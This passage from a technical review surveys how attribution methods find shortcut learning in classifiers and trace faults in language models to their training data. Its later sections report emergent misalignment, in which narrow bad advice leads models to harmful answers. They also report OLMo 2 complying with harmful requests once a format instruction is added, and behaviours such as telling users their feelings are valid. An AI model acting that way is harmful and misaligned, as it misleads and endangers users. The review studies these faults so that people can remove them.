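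| Measure | Shortcut | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known shortcut | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Cause for concern | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | Tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm | Blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

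The heat maps marked the tag when it was present but largely missed the blur. They also tended to mark the tag for the normal model, whose maps had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 with the ideal map for a model that relies on the tag. Guided Backprop was best at finding the tag but also the most prone to false alarms.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no useful warning when the images lack the shortcut, but their scores don't fully support this. For three of the four methods, the cause-for-concern score for the tag was below 0.4, so the spurious model's maps looked different from the normal model's. But an engineer who receives a single model has no normal model to compare it with, and an odd-looking map of an untagged hand doesn't suggest that the problem is a tag.

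They also tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example images. When the user tested for the planted shortcuts, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. When the user tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist, the results for the spurious and normal models were too similar to tell apart.

### Ranking training images by their influence on the loss

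For the third kind of explanation, error attribution, Adebayo and colleagues used influence functions to rank the training images by their effect on the loss for a test image. Influence estimates can be unreliable in deep networks, so they computed the estimates on a linear model that imitated the original network. The two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87.

They then measured what fraction of the top-ranked training images belonged to the same class as the test image. Researchers usually take a high fraction as a sign that the ranking makes sense. For test images that contained the shortcut, however, the fraction was higher in the spurious models, so someone who checked only the classes would be reassured by a faulty model. The higher fraction is what one would expect if the ranking for a tagged test image favors tagged training images, which all belong to one class.

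One can discover the tag this way only by starting from a tagged test image and noticing that the top-ranked training images also have tags. For test images without the shortcut, a statistical test couldn't distinguish the spurious model from the normal one. Other ways of ranking training images would probably have done little better, because the influence rankings correlated with those from TracIn (0.76) and representer points (0.88).

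Explaining the log odds of the correct class instead of the loss would have given the same ranking by magnitude, so the choice of test image matters much more than the choice between these two quantities.

### What 200 people concluded from the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge dog-breed classifiers. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of them learned in advance that the model might rely on a shortcut, and the others didn't. The median ratings were:

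| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the participants who knew about possible shortcuts and used TCAV rejected the spurious model. Among those who didn't know, every explanation lowered the model's median rating from 4 to 3, which still isn't a rejection.

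The influence ranking is the only explanation in the table whose median rating was the same for both models. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the spurious model's rating was one point lower than the normal model's, whether or not participants knew what to look for. This is discouraging for error attribution, but the comparison doesn't isolate the choice between loss and output. The influence ranking showed participants whole training images, while SmoothGrad highlighted pixels in the image they were viewing, and this difference may matter more than that choice.

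*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment with a more conspicuous shortcut. The researchers trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs, using pictures with every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network could tell the backgrounds apart with 97% accuracy when there was no animal in the picture. Most of the 15 output attribution methods they tested clearly marked the background.

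In a study of 54 people, a model that relied on the background received median ratings of 2, 2 and 3 with three kinds of heat map, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted an unexpected part of the image, yet some still recommended the model. Participants were more critical of a model trained on data in which 10% of the labels were wrong, giving it medians of 1, 2 and 1, but they based these ratings mainly on its predictions. The heat maps for mislabelled training images looked much the same whether the model had learned from the wrong label or the right one.

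### Why it helps to know where to look

To find a shortcut with heat maps, an auditor has to choose an image that contains it, generate the map for the class it is associated with, and recognise that the highlighted region is irrelevant. Each step is easier for someone who already knows about the shortcut. Most demonstrations of explanation methods use shortcuts that the researchers already know about, so they provide little evidence of how often the methods would work without that knowledge.

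Labels can help an engineer choose which images to inspect. Suppose that 2% of a hospital's radiographs have a misleading tag. If the engineer looks at heat maps for twenty random radiographs, there is a 67% chance that none will have the tag. But if tagged radiographs account for half of the model's mistakes, a random sample of twenty misclassified radiographs will almost certainly include several. This benefit comes from using the labels to select the mistakes, so the engineer can still explain them with ordinary output attributions.

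Sorting doesn't help when the mistake comes from the shortcut's absence. In one experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, the training images of sheep had a red square in the corner and those of cows didn't. The model often mistook sheep without the square for cows. In one such image, Grad-CAM, an output attribution method, mainly highlighted the sheep because there was no square. Ranking the training images by how similar their loss gradients were to the test image's turned up sheep with red squares, and maps of those training images highlighted the square.

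### Word overlap in text classifiers

Highlighting parts of the input is also uninformative when the shortcut is a relation between words. In natural language inference, a model predicts whether the first of two sentences implies the second. Many models have learned to answer yes when the sentences share most of their words. Researchers built the HANS test set to expose this shortcut. Only half of its pairs are true implications, but in every pair, all the words of the second sentence appear in the first, so highlighting the shared words would highlight the whole second sentence.

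*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* instead looked for word overlap in the training examples that most influenced BERT, a language model, on this task. For a HANS pair about a secretary who encouraged a manager, the most influential training pairs had little to do with offices, but the two sentences in each pair shared many words. The researchers fitted a curve of overlap against influence, whose coefficient is positive if overlap is highest among the most supportive and most opposing examples. The average coefficient was about 0.0033 on HANS and 0.00065 on ordinary sentence pairs. When the researchers negated the second sentence, the coefficient for overlap fell sharply, and the coefficient for negation changed from negative to positive.

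The study describes such a pattern as "necessary" but not "sufficient" evidence that the model used the shortcut. The researchers also knew to measure overlap because earlier work had identified it. Because they explained the model's own prediction, the study shows an advantage of looking at training examples, but that advantage need not depend on the loss.

In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021), Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues tested whether people could find a shortcut without being told what it was. They planted words in film reviews, such as neutral adjectives that appeared only in positive reviews during training but in both positive and negative reviews during testing. Nine graduate students looked at reviews that the model had misclassified and tried to name the planted words. Their accuracy was 3.7% with an influence ranking of training reviews,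 31.6% with output attributions for the words of the misclassified review, and 47.0% with an influence ranking that also highlighted the most influential words in the training reviews. Most students gave up early when they had only the influence ranking.

Nine people is a small sample, but the differences are large, and everyone was looking at mistakes. The influence scores were computed for the prediction, but with only two classes, scores for the loss would have put the training reviews in the same order by magnitude. Switching to the loss therefore probably would not have helped the plain ranking, whereas highlighting the relevant words made it the best of the three methods.

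Pezeshkpour and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. They collected the output attributions for tweets that a toxicity classifier had got wrong and removed commonly hateful words. The highest-ranked remaining tokens included "the", "@", the colon and the ampersand. Masking one of the top tokens changed between 7% and 14% of the predictions for tweets that contained it, compared with 1.8% for a random token. Output attribution on a model's mistakes, the simple baseline for error attribution, can therefore uncover a shortcut that nobody has specified in advance. But it needs test data in which the shortcut leads to mistakes, which Pezeshkpour and colleagues call the biggest caveat to their approach.

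### The missing comparison

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested loss and output attributions on the same planted shortcuts, using the same features or training examples for both. The experiment with sheep and cows comes closest, but it compares attributions to pixels in a test image with attributions to pixels in training images, so it changes both the quantity being attributed and the pixels it is attributed to.

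*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* also includes a larger test, in which the researchers varied the proportion of dog training images with a coloured patch from 0% to 100%. They then added the patch to test images of ships. As the proportion rose, the model mistook more of these ships for dogs, and in the training images that most increased the loss on the ships, a larger share of the most important pixels lay inside the patch. This shows that the method responds to how much the model relies on the patch. But the patch was visible in the ship images, so an output attribution might have found it too, and the test didn't include one. Standard influence functions did worse than gradient similarity in this study, often returning unusual training images that had little in common with the test image.

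Other recent tests explain only outputs, and several are more encouraging than the earlier ones:

- *Hide and Seek* (2026) planted coloured blocks at 11 different rates. The average size of its attributions to visual concepts rose with the model's reliance on the blocks, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets.
- *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five misleading sounds, four of which the models learned to use. By looking for sounds that recurred across many explanations, it correctly described three of them. It described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound. There were no false alarms.
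- *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares how different models distribute attribution among image regions over a whole dataset, so nobody has to mark the shortcut beforehand.

These methods combine many explanations, while the participants in the user studies judged a few at a time. That may explain much of the difference, since a tag that looks unremarkable in one heat map becomes suspicious when it appears in hundreds.

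### Starting from the errors

A more direct way to find a shortcut is to compare the model's accuracy on different groups of cases. Suppose a model misclassifies 5% of 900 untagged healthy knees and 60% of 100 tagged ones. Its overall error rate on these knees is 10.5%, which might seem acceptable, but tagged knees account for 60 of the 105 mistakes. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that validation and test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, which keeps the average accuracy high.

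This comparison requires someone to think of grouping the images by tag. It also doesn't prove that the tag causes the mistakes, because the tagged knees might come from a hospital with more difficult cases. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) addresses both problems for text. A language model suggests superficial patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence, and writes each one as an automatic test that can be run on any text. The method discards patterns that don't predict a label. For each remaining pattern, it takes the texts where the label the pattern suggests is wrong and measures how often the classifier chooses that label anyway. If the rate is unusually high, another language model rewrites the texts to remove the pattern while preserving their meaning, and the method checks whether the classifier's probability for the label falls.

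This procedure confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten patterns found in a natural language inference dataset, and that RoBERTa, a related model, relied on six. One pattern multiplied the odds of its label by ten in the data, but neither model relied on it. The procedure doesn't need attribution, but it can find only patterns that a short piece of code can recognise. A rewrite may also change more than the intended pattern.

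Errors on the training data are less useful because a network can eventually memorise the conflicting cases. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) points out that the loss then no longer separates them from the agreeing cases. But slightly altering the inputs changes the predictions for conflicting cases much more often, because those answers were memorised. Kumar used this difference to rebalance the training data for a task in which the background is a shortcut for the type of bird. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known.

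Another approach sorts the data by how strongly a shortcut is present. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, did this for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For each class, they selected the five neurons in a network's second-to-last layer that contributed most to the class score. People then looked at a few images that strongly activated each neuron and judged whether it responded to the object or to something irrelevant, such as the water around an otter. They labelled 630 of the 5,000 class-neuron pairs as spurious, across 357 classes. Images in each of these classes can then be sorted by how strongly they activate its spurious neurons, which for otters puts those in water at one end and those on land at the other.

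Wang and colleagues then compared accuracy at the two ends for 89 models. On average, every model was 10 to 30 percentage points less accurate when the spurious cues were weak. In 15.7% of the classes, however, the models did worse when the cues were strong. For example, the body of a car is a spurious cue for the class "car wheel", but it also indicates several classes of car. Accuracy on car wheels was 54.2 points lower when the car was prominent. The same cue can therefore help with some images and cause mistakes on others, and an average over classes can hide this.

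They also retrained the models' final layer on the 100 images in each class with the weakest spurious cues. This reduced the gap in accuracy to less than five points, while overall accuracy fell by one to three points. Retraining on images that the model had misclassified did not close the gap and reduced overall accuracy by more. Because models make mistakes for many reasons, misclassified images are a poor substitute for conflicting cases.

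Attribution helped here by suggesting which groups to compare. Choosing neurons by their contribution to a class score is a form of output attribution, and it let people judge 5,000 candidate cues instead of searching more than a million images. The correct labels were needed only afterwards, to measure accuracy at each end of the ranking, which didn't require attributing the loss.

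## Evidence from changing the training data and retraining

Retraining a model without certain training examples is the strongest check on a claim that they caused a fault, because it shows whether the fault weakens. A ranking of training examples can look convincing and still fail this check, because an example may resemble the mistake without having caused it.

Removing any tenth of the data shrinks the training set, so researchers compare the result with a control model trained after removing the same number of random examples. They also repeat each run several times or keep the order of the examples fixed to account for randomness in training.

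Even with good controls, if the fault weakens after retraining, we learn only that the removed examples contributed to it as a group, not which of them mattered or what the model had learned from them. If the fault persists, the removed examples may still have helped cause it in the original model, because the remaining data may teach the same thing.

### Wrong labels and self-influence

In the early experiments, researchers mostly looked for wrong labels. Ghorbani and Zou deliberately mislabelled 600 of 3,000 examples in a spam dataset, 100 of 1,000 flower photographs, and 100 of 1,000 pictures of clothing. They found the wrong labels early when they inspected the examples from lowest to highest data Shapley value. Ranking examples by the effect of leaving each one out worked reasonably well for the flowers but was about as good as random inspection for the other two datasets.

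Ghorbani and Zou also retrained models that predict cancer from the records of 1,000 patients. Accuracy fell when they removed the most valuable patients first and rose when they removed the least valuable first. A patient can have a low value without being mislabelled. In a similar experiment on colon cancer, patients from the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value as a group. Age was the best predictor of the disease overall, but in Nottingham healthy and diagnosed patients did not differ significantly in age. Ghorbani and Zou think the centre's patients differed from the general population.

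Garima and colleagues tested TracIn on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images, after changing 10% of the labels to the wrong class that a trained model scored highest. They ranked the images by self-influence, an image's TracIn score for its own loss. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and representer points. Correcting the labels found with TracIn and retraining also improved test accuracy more than correcting those found with the other methods.

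The 2023 textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* explains that this works because a mislabelled example is "one of its kind". Training on other examples does little to lower its loss, so the model has to learn it separately. The explanation still holds for newer methods such as *f-INE* (2025), which allows for random variation between training runs and did about as well as TracIn at finding mislabelled handwritten digits.

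The same property makes self-influence a poor way to find a shortcut. When the training example and the test case are the same, the TracIn formula becomes

$$\text{TracIn}(z,z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \lVert\nabla L(z,\theta_i)\rVert^2,$$

so the score is high for any example with large gradients, whatever the reason. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that outliers can have such large gradients that TracIn overestimates their influence.

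The two-feature model from earlier, trained with 10% conflicting rows, has weights of 0.7 on the real sign and 0.2 on the shortcut. Its error is 0.1 on an agreeing row and 0.5 on a conflicting one. The squared gradient is eight times the squared error, so at this checkpoint the self-influence is $0.08\eta$ for an agreeing row and $2\eta$ for a conflicting one. The conflicting rows score 25 times as high even though all their labels are correct. An engineer who deleted the highest-scoring rows would remove the evidence against the shortcut and keep the rows that train the model to use it.

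Data Shapley can avoid this problem if the held-out cases come from the population where the model will be used. Ghorbani and Zou tried this with a model that classifies faces by gender. Only 21% of the people in the training images were women and 5% were black, while the target images represented the groups equally. They computed each training image's value on the target data, then removed the images with negative values and weighted the rest by value. Accuracy on separate target images rose from 84.1% to 91.5%. All the images with negative values showed men, and the fifth with the highest values showed women.

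This is better evidence about misgeneralization than finding flipped labels, because the low-value images weren't necessarily mislabelled. But the gain depended on having labelled images from a balanced population. Anyone who has those could also compare the model's accuracy for men and women and give more weight to the group with the lower accuracy, without using attribution.

### Which bad advice spreads

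Much of the recent work on language models concerns emergent misalignment, a form of misgeneralization in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as unsafe advice about cars, begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Emergent misalignment suits retraining experiments because the training set is small and the researchers know which data caused the change.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* whether all bad examples contribute equally. They trained OLMo 3 7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, on 5,900 examples of bad advice about cars, careers or education. They asked the model 44 questions ten times each, and another language model scored the answers from 0 to 9 for how well they matched human values. The researchers counted answers that scored below 3 as misaligned. Before this training, more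 than 95% of the model's answers were aligned.

To rank the training examples, they used the judge's scores to weight the gradients of the model's own answers, with better and worse answers to the same question counting in opposite directions. The ranking therefore reflects what made the answers worse, and ignores what all the answers have in common, such as being in English. They removed a fifth of the career advice and retrained 12 times for each condition:

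| Examples removed (20%) | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | Little change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and answers, recognised all the training examples as unsafe but was less useful for predicting which would do the most damage. The loss on a training example was also a poor predictor, unlike in the search for wrong labels.

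The researchers also split the data into tenths by influence and trained on one tenth at a time. The most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than a random tenth did, and the least influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points lower. But the least influential examples also taught the intended bad advice less well. Training on the bottom fifth reduced bad answers within the narrow subject from about 95% to just under 80%. The influence ranking therefore partly reflects how strongly an example teaches the narrow task, not only how much the resulting behavior generalizes beyond it.

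Paulo and colleagues couldn't explain what made an example influential. Confident and clearly wrong advice tended to rank higher, but selecting examples by these qualities changed the misalignment rate less than selecting them by influence. The ranking also depended on the model, so an example that is harmless for one model may not be harmless for another. Scores from other models generally worked less well for OLMo than its own scores, and for career and educational advice, the rankings from two models were sometimes negatively correlated.

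### Attributing a direction inside the model

A single bad answer contains much that is unrelated to what makes it bad. *Concept Influence*, published in February 2026 by researchers at FAR.AI and other organisations, describes a model that answered a question about revenge with violent advice and also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Influence functions traced this answer to training examples about topics such as legal terms and tax relief.

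Concept Influence instead starts with a direction in the model's activations, the numbers its neurons produce. The direction represents a trait such as "evil" or flattery, and researchers can find it by comparing activations for text that shows the trait with activations for text that doesn't. The method then replaces the gradient of the test loss in the usual influence function with the gradient of the activation along this direction. This estimates which training examples strengthened the trait, whatever words the model used to express it.

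The study also derives two faster scores. If we ignore the Hessian and how a parameter change carries over from one example to another, the influence is roughly how far a training example moves the activations along the direction. The projection difference measures this by comparing the training answer with the answer the model would already have given. The vector filter measures only how strongly the training answer points in the direction. On 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds and the projection difference 142, compared with 1,170 for Concept Influence and 1,161 for influence functions, not counting the time to calculate the inverse Hessian.

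*Concept Influence* reports experiments with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets, each with half good examples and half bad ones. The bad examples were extreme opinions, wrong medical advice, insecure code or mistaken math solutions, depending on the dataset. The models were retrained without the examples that had the highest or lowest attribution scores, and a language model rated their answers from 0 to 100 for a trait such as "evil". For Qwen and the "evil" trait, the Concept Influence method changed the ratings most on all four datasets. Training only on the examples it selected could make the trait stronger than training on the full dataset. With insecure code, the trait score was roughly 1% for the full dataset and around 10% for the selected subset.

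The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics data. A mistaken calculation doesn't sound evil, so the activations it produces may not point in the evil direction, even if training on it makes the model worse. Gradients can detect this effect because they estimate how training on the example changes the parameters.

Another experiment used real data, the OpenAssistant conversations, of which 2–3% are toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest also gave a test score of 67, but lowered the evil score to 0.8. Some of this reduction may come from training on less data, since the evil score generally rose with the amount of data.

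### When removing influential examples does little

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They wrote suitable refusals to 300 such questions and used influence functions to find the training examples that most affected the probability of these refusals. The loss is the negative log probability of the correct answer, here the refusal, so this is error attribution with the sign reversed.

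For each of four open models with one to seven billion parameters, the researchers selected the 2.5% of training examples that seemed most helpful and the 2.5% that seemed most harmful. They then retrained the models after either deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight, always presenting the data in the same order. One example ranked as harmful confidently compared two pieces of music when the question gave little reason to think the model knew either.

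The results were unstable, often no better than with random examples, and sometimes in the opposite direction from the prediction. Other weights didn't help either. The scores were therefore a poor guide to the effect of deleting the examples, though this doesn't contradict the mathematics, which concerns very small changes in weight.

The same examples were much more useful when the researchers kept the questions and replaced the answers with refusals. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions that each model then declined to answer:

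| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

The gains came with a drop in the share of OLMo 2 7B's refusals that were appropriate, from 77% to 68%, when the "harmful" examples were the ones with new answers.

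Luo and colleagues present this as evidence that influence functions find good places to intervene, and the comparison with random examples supports them. But rewriting the answers also teaches the model something new, so it can't show that the original answers caused the fault. Many of the selected questions were also hard or impossible to answer, which makes them natural examples for teaching a model to refuse. On OLMo 2 1B, when the new answers were refusals, ranking examples by the size of their influence alone did about as well as taking its sign into account. The scores therefore identified relevant examples more reliably than they separated helpful ones from harmful ones.

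A test on refusing dangerous requests gave similar results. On one set of such requests, OLMo 2 7B had a safety score of 0.79 with the original data, 0.78 after deleting either the helpful or the harmful examples, and 0.88 after rewriting the helpful ones as refusals. The last model also refused far more harmless requests. When the researchers instead rewrote examples to encourage compliance, the score fell to 0.33 with the helpful examples, 0.35 with random ones and 0.47 with the harmful ones. On these requests, selecting examples by influence did little or no more damage than selecting them at random. On another set, HarmBench, rewriting the helpful examples did clearly more damage, lowering the score to 0.42, compared with 0.63 for random ones.

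### Behaviours that survive filtering

In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee tried to remove seven behaviours that OLMo 3 7B showed after learning to act as an assistant, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. To save compute, they trained a version of the assistant on 25,000 documents. They ranked the documents with influence functions, activation-based scores, probes (simple classifiers that read the model's activations) and a language-model judge. Removing the top-ranked 10% or 25% rarely worked better than removing random documents. Refusing harmful requests was the only behaviour they could reliably filter out.

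Only about 0.2% of the documents combined the word "valid" with words like "feelings" or "concern". Yet removing the top-ranked 10% didn't stop the model from telling people that their feelings were valid. Training only on coding problems also produced most of the behaviours to some degree, but not refusal. Rosser and Lee suggest that the model had already learned many of them in an earlier stage of training and that almost any assistant data would bring them out. If so, the attribution methods could not have succeeded, because the responsible data weren't among the documents they ranked.

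Removing the documents that a probe selected and retraining greatly reduced the model's references to ethical theories. But the retrained model's scores on all the other behaviours resembled those of the model before assistant training, so the training had largely failed to make it an assistant. Removing data can therefore reduce a fault by making the whole model worse, and researchers need to measure unrelated abilities to detect this.

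To check that their methods worked at all, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. They removed half of the mixture according to each ranking and measured how often the retrained model gave misaligned answers:

| Ranking method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
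| Influence functions | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| True source of each example | 6,000 | 0% |

Influence functions removed more of the risky examples than the activation method did but reduced misalignment much less. A method can evidently find bad examples without finding the ones that contribute most to the misalignment. Many tests measure only whether a method finds bad examples, because real training data don't come with a list of the responsible ones, as *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) points out. Researchers plant harmful examples and check whether the method ranks them near the top, which they can do without retraining the model.

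The table also suggests why removing training examples often helps less than hoped. Filtering with influence functions left 1,751 risky examples in the data. Paulo and colleagues found that a random 5% of their bad advice, about 300 examples, was enough to produce roughly the same misalignment as the whole dataset. If a few hundred examples can cause a fault, a method has to find nearly all the harmful ones, and one that finds 70% may achieve little even if every example it flags did contribute.

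### A natural fault in OLMo 2

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied a fault that nobody had planted. OLMo 2 7B learned first from example answers and then from 378,000 preference pairs, each containing a prompt, an accepted answer and a rejected one. After the first stage, the model refused certain harmful requests. After the second, it still refused them on their own but often complied if they included an instruction about the answer's form, such as a word limit.

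The instruction has no bearing on whether a request is harmful, yet changing only the instruction changed the model's answer. This is spurious reliance in the sense used here, although nobody has shown exactly how the instruction predicted compliance in the training data.

The researchers built a probe from 150 artificial prompts that produced the fault. For each prompt, they took the difference between the average activations for the later model's harmful answer and those for the earlier model's refusal, then averaged these differences across prompts. They compared this average with the corresponding difference between the accepted and rejected answers in every preference pair. In the highest-ranked pairs, the prompt asked for something harmful or explicit, the accepted answer complied, and the rejected one refused.

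They then changed the data, repeated the preference training, and measured the rate of harmful answers on 120 prompts from real conversations:

- Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, reduced the rate by 63%.
- Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs reduced it by 78%, with a small loss in mathematical ability.
- Removing every pair with an answer from any of four language models, out of the 20 that had supplied answers, reduced it by 84%.

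Filtering had little effect on mathematics or instruction following. In the more detailed results, both filtering and swapping slightly increased refusals of harmless requests.

The 63% result is the best evidence that these pairs helped cause the fault, because the researchers also removed random pairs as a control. Swapping the answers teaches the model to refuse, so it might have helped even if the original pairs had been harmless. Removing four models' answers probably deleted much more data, about 37% of the pairs if all 20 models had supplied answers equally often.

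GPT-4o, another language model, had graded the answers, and the one with the best grade became the accepted answer. Many of the highest-ranked pairs therefore look like labelling errors, in which the grader preferred an answer it should have marked down. The wrong labels and the shortcut may be part of the same problem, since the prompts in these pairs often gave detailed instructions about tone and format. The retraining results don't explain why the model complied only when given such an instruction.

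### Probe, gradients and judge

Goodfire compared the probe with LESS, a gradient-based approximation to influence functions that was adapted to preference pairs, and with a language-model judge that ranked pairs by how much more toxic the accepted answer was than the rejected one. When 30,000 pairs were removed, removing those selected by the probe reduced the harmful behaviour most. At the smallest removal size, both alternatives did better than the probe, so its advantage was in finding a large set of relevant pairs rather than in identifying the very worst ones.

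Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with the gradient-based method and $500 with the judge. These figures leave out the cost of finding the 150 prompts. To find them, the researchers took 8,000 prompts and had both versions of the model generate 100 answers to each prompt with the extra instruction and 100 without it. A language model then had to score all 3.2 million answers. The probe and the gradient-based method both used the 150 prompts, so the omission doesn't affect the comparison between them, but it does understate their cost relative to the judge, which didn't need the prompts.

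No method was best in every experiment. Using the judge removed all the misalignment in Rosser and Lee's mixture of financial advice and harmless conversations, where bad examples are easy to recognise by reading them. When Paulo and colleagues used only bad examples, recognising bad advice did not help, and gradients did better than the WildGuard classifier. When they mixed equal amounts of good and bad advice, WildGuard could change the misalignment rate as much as influence functions could.

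### Attributing a loss or a known behaviour

Most of the language-model studies began with an unwanted behaviour that someone had already noticed and described. Attributing a loss requires correct answers but no such description.

| Study | Number attributed | Loss or known behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and Zou | Performance on held-out cases | Loss or accuracy |
| Garima and colleagues | Each training example's own loss | Loss, using a label that may be wrong |
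| Luo and colleagues | Probability of suitable refusals | Loss, on answers written for a known weakness |
| *Concept Influence* | Activation along a chosen direction | Known behaviour |
| Paulo and colleagues | A judge's scores for the model's answers | Known behaviour |
| Xiao and Aranguri | Similarity to a known change in activations | Known behaviour |
| Rosser and Lee | Several scores for each chosen behaviour | Known behaviour |

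The successes with emergent misalignment and OLMo 2 are therefore evidence that training-data attribution can find the source of a known fault, but they provide little evidence about whether attributing errors would have revealed the fault. Luo and colleagues ran the one language-model study that attributed a loss on correct answers, and it was also the one in which deleting the examples identified by attribution had no reliable effect. The studies also differed in their models, data and behaviours, so this result doesn't show that the loss was the wrong quantity to attribute.

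Xiao and Aranguri tried to find faults without specifying them in advance. They took random prompts, computed how the model's answers had changed during preference training, and grouped the prompts by which training pairs had similar differences in activation. Two of the groups contained harmful requests that the model had begun to answer. Only some of these requests included an instruction about form. The researchers do not claim that the grouping alone would have led them to the fault.

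## Evidence from editing the model's components

Researchers can test whether one of a model's components contributes to an error by ablating it (switching it off). This takes moments, whereas retraining takes hours or days. If the component contributes to the error, the loss on the affected cases should fall. Researchers set the component's activation to zero, to its average over many inputs (mean ablation), or to its value on another input (resample ablation), and the change in loss measures how much the component contributed.

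Ablating components one at a time requires running the model once per component, and a large model can have millions of them. One shortcut is to compute the gradient of the loss once and use it to estimate the effect of every ablation, but these estimates are accurate only for small changes. Another is to ablate many random components together and estimate each one's effect statistically.

### COAR's random ablations

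COAR, from *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, uses random ablations. For ResNet-50, the 50-layer image classifier mentioned earlier, the components are its 22,720 convolutional filters, which are small pattern detectors. COAR explains one image at a time:

1. Set the weights of a random 5% of the filters to zero and run the model on the image.
2. Record the correct-class margin, which is the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other class. A negative margin means that the model is wrong.
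3. Repeat this 100,000 times with different random filters.
4. Fit a linear model, $\text{margin} \approx b + \sum_{i\ \text{kept}} w_i$, which adds up one weight for each filter that remains.

A filter with a negative $w_i$ pushes the model towards a mistake on this image. Since the margin depends on the correct label, this is a form of error attribution.

The researchers then ablated new random sets of filters and compared the predicted margins with the actual ones. For ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.65 with COAR, 0.34 when they estimated the weights by ablating one filter at a time, and 0.17 when they used gradients. COAR also did best on two other image classifiers, with correlations of about 0.75.

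As Zhang and colleagues note, adding up separate scores ignores the relationships between components. This matters if a model has backup components. Suppose filters A and B both detect a hospital tag, and either one is enough to produce the wrong diagnosis. Ablating A alone changes nothing. In COAR's random ablations, ablating A matters only in the 5% of runs where B is also ablated, so A's score is 5% of the effect of ablating both. B's score is the same, so their sum predicts only a tenth of the true effect. The Shapley value would assign half of the effect to each filter.

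### Correcting errors by removing filters

To edit a model, the researchers choose target cases, on which they want it to improve, and reference cases, on which its behaviour should stay the same. They compute COAR weights for all of them and score each component with a two-sample t-statistic:

$$\tau_i = \frac{\mu_i(T) - \mu_i(R)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2(T)/|T| + \sigma_i^2(R)/|R|}}.$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the mean and variance of component $i$'s weights over the target cases $T$ or the reference cases $R$. The researchers then ablate the components with the most negative scores, which do more harm on the target cases than on the reference cases.

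ResNet-50 labelled a picture of a ballpoint pen as a keyboard, and ablating three filters corrected the mistake. The edit reduced the margin most on pictures of crosswords, so the filters may have responded to grids of letters. The researchers could correct every mistake in the ImageNet validation set with a separate edit, each with a median loss of about 0.2 percentage points in overall accuracy. But each edit required the image's correct label, so these results don't show that removing a few filters would prevent new mistakes.

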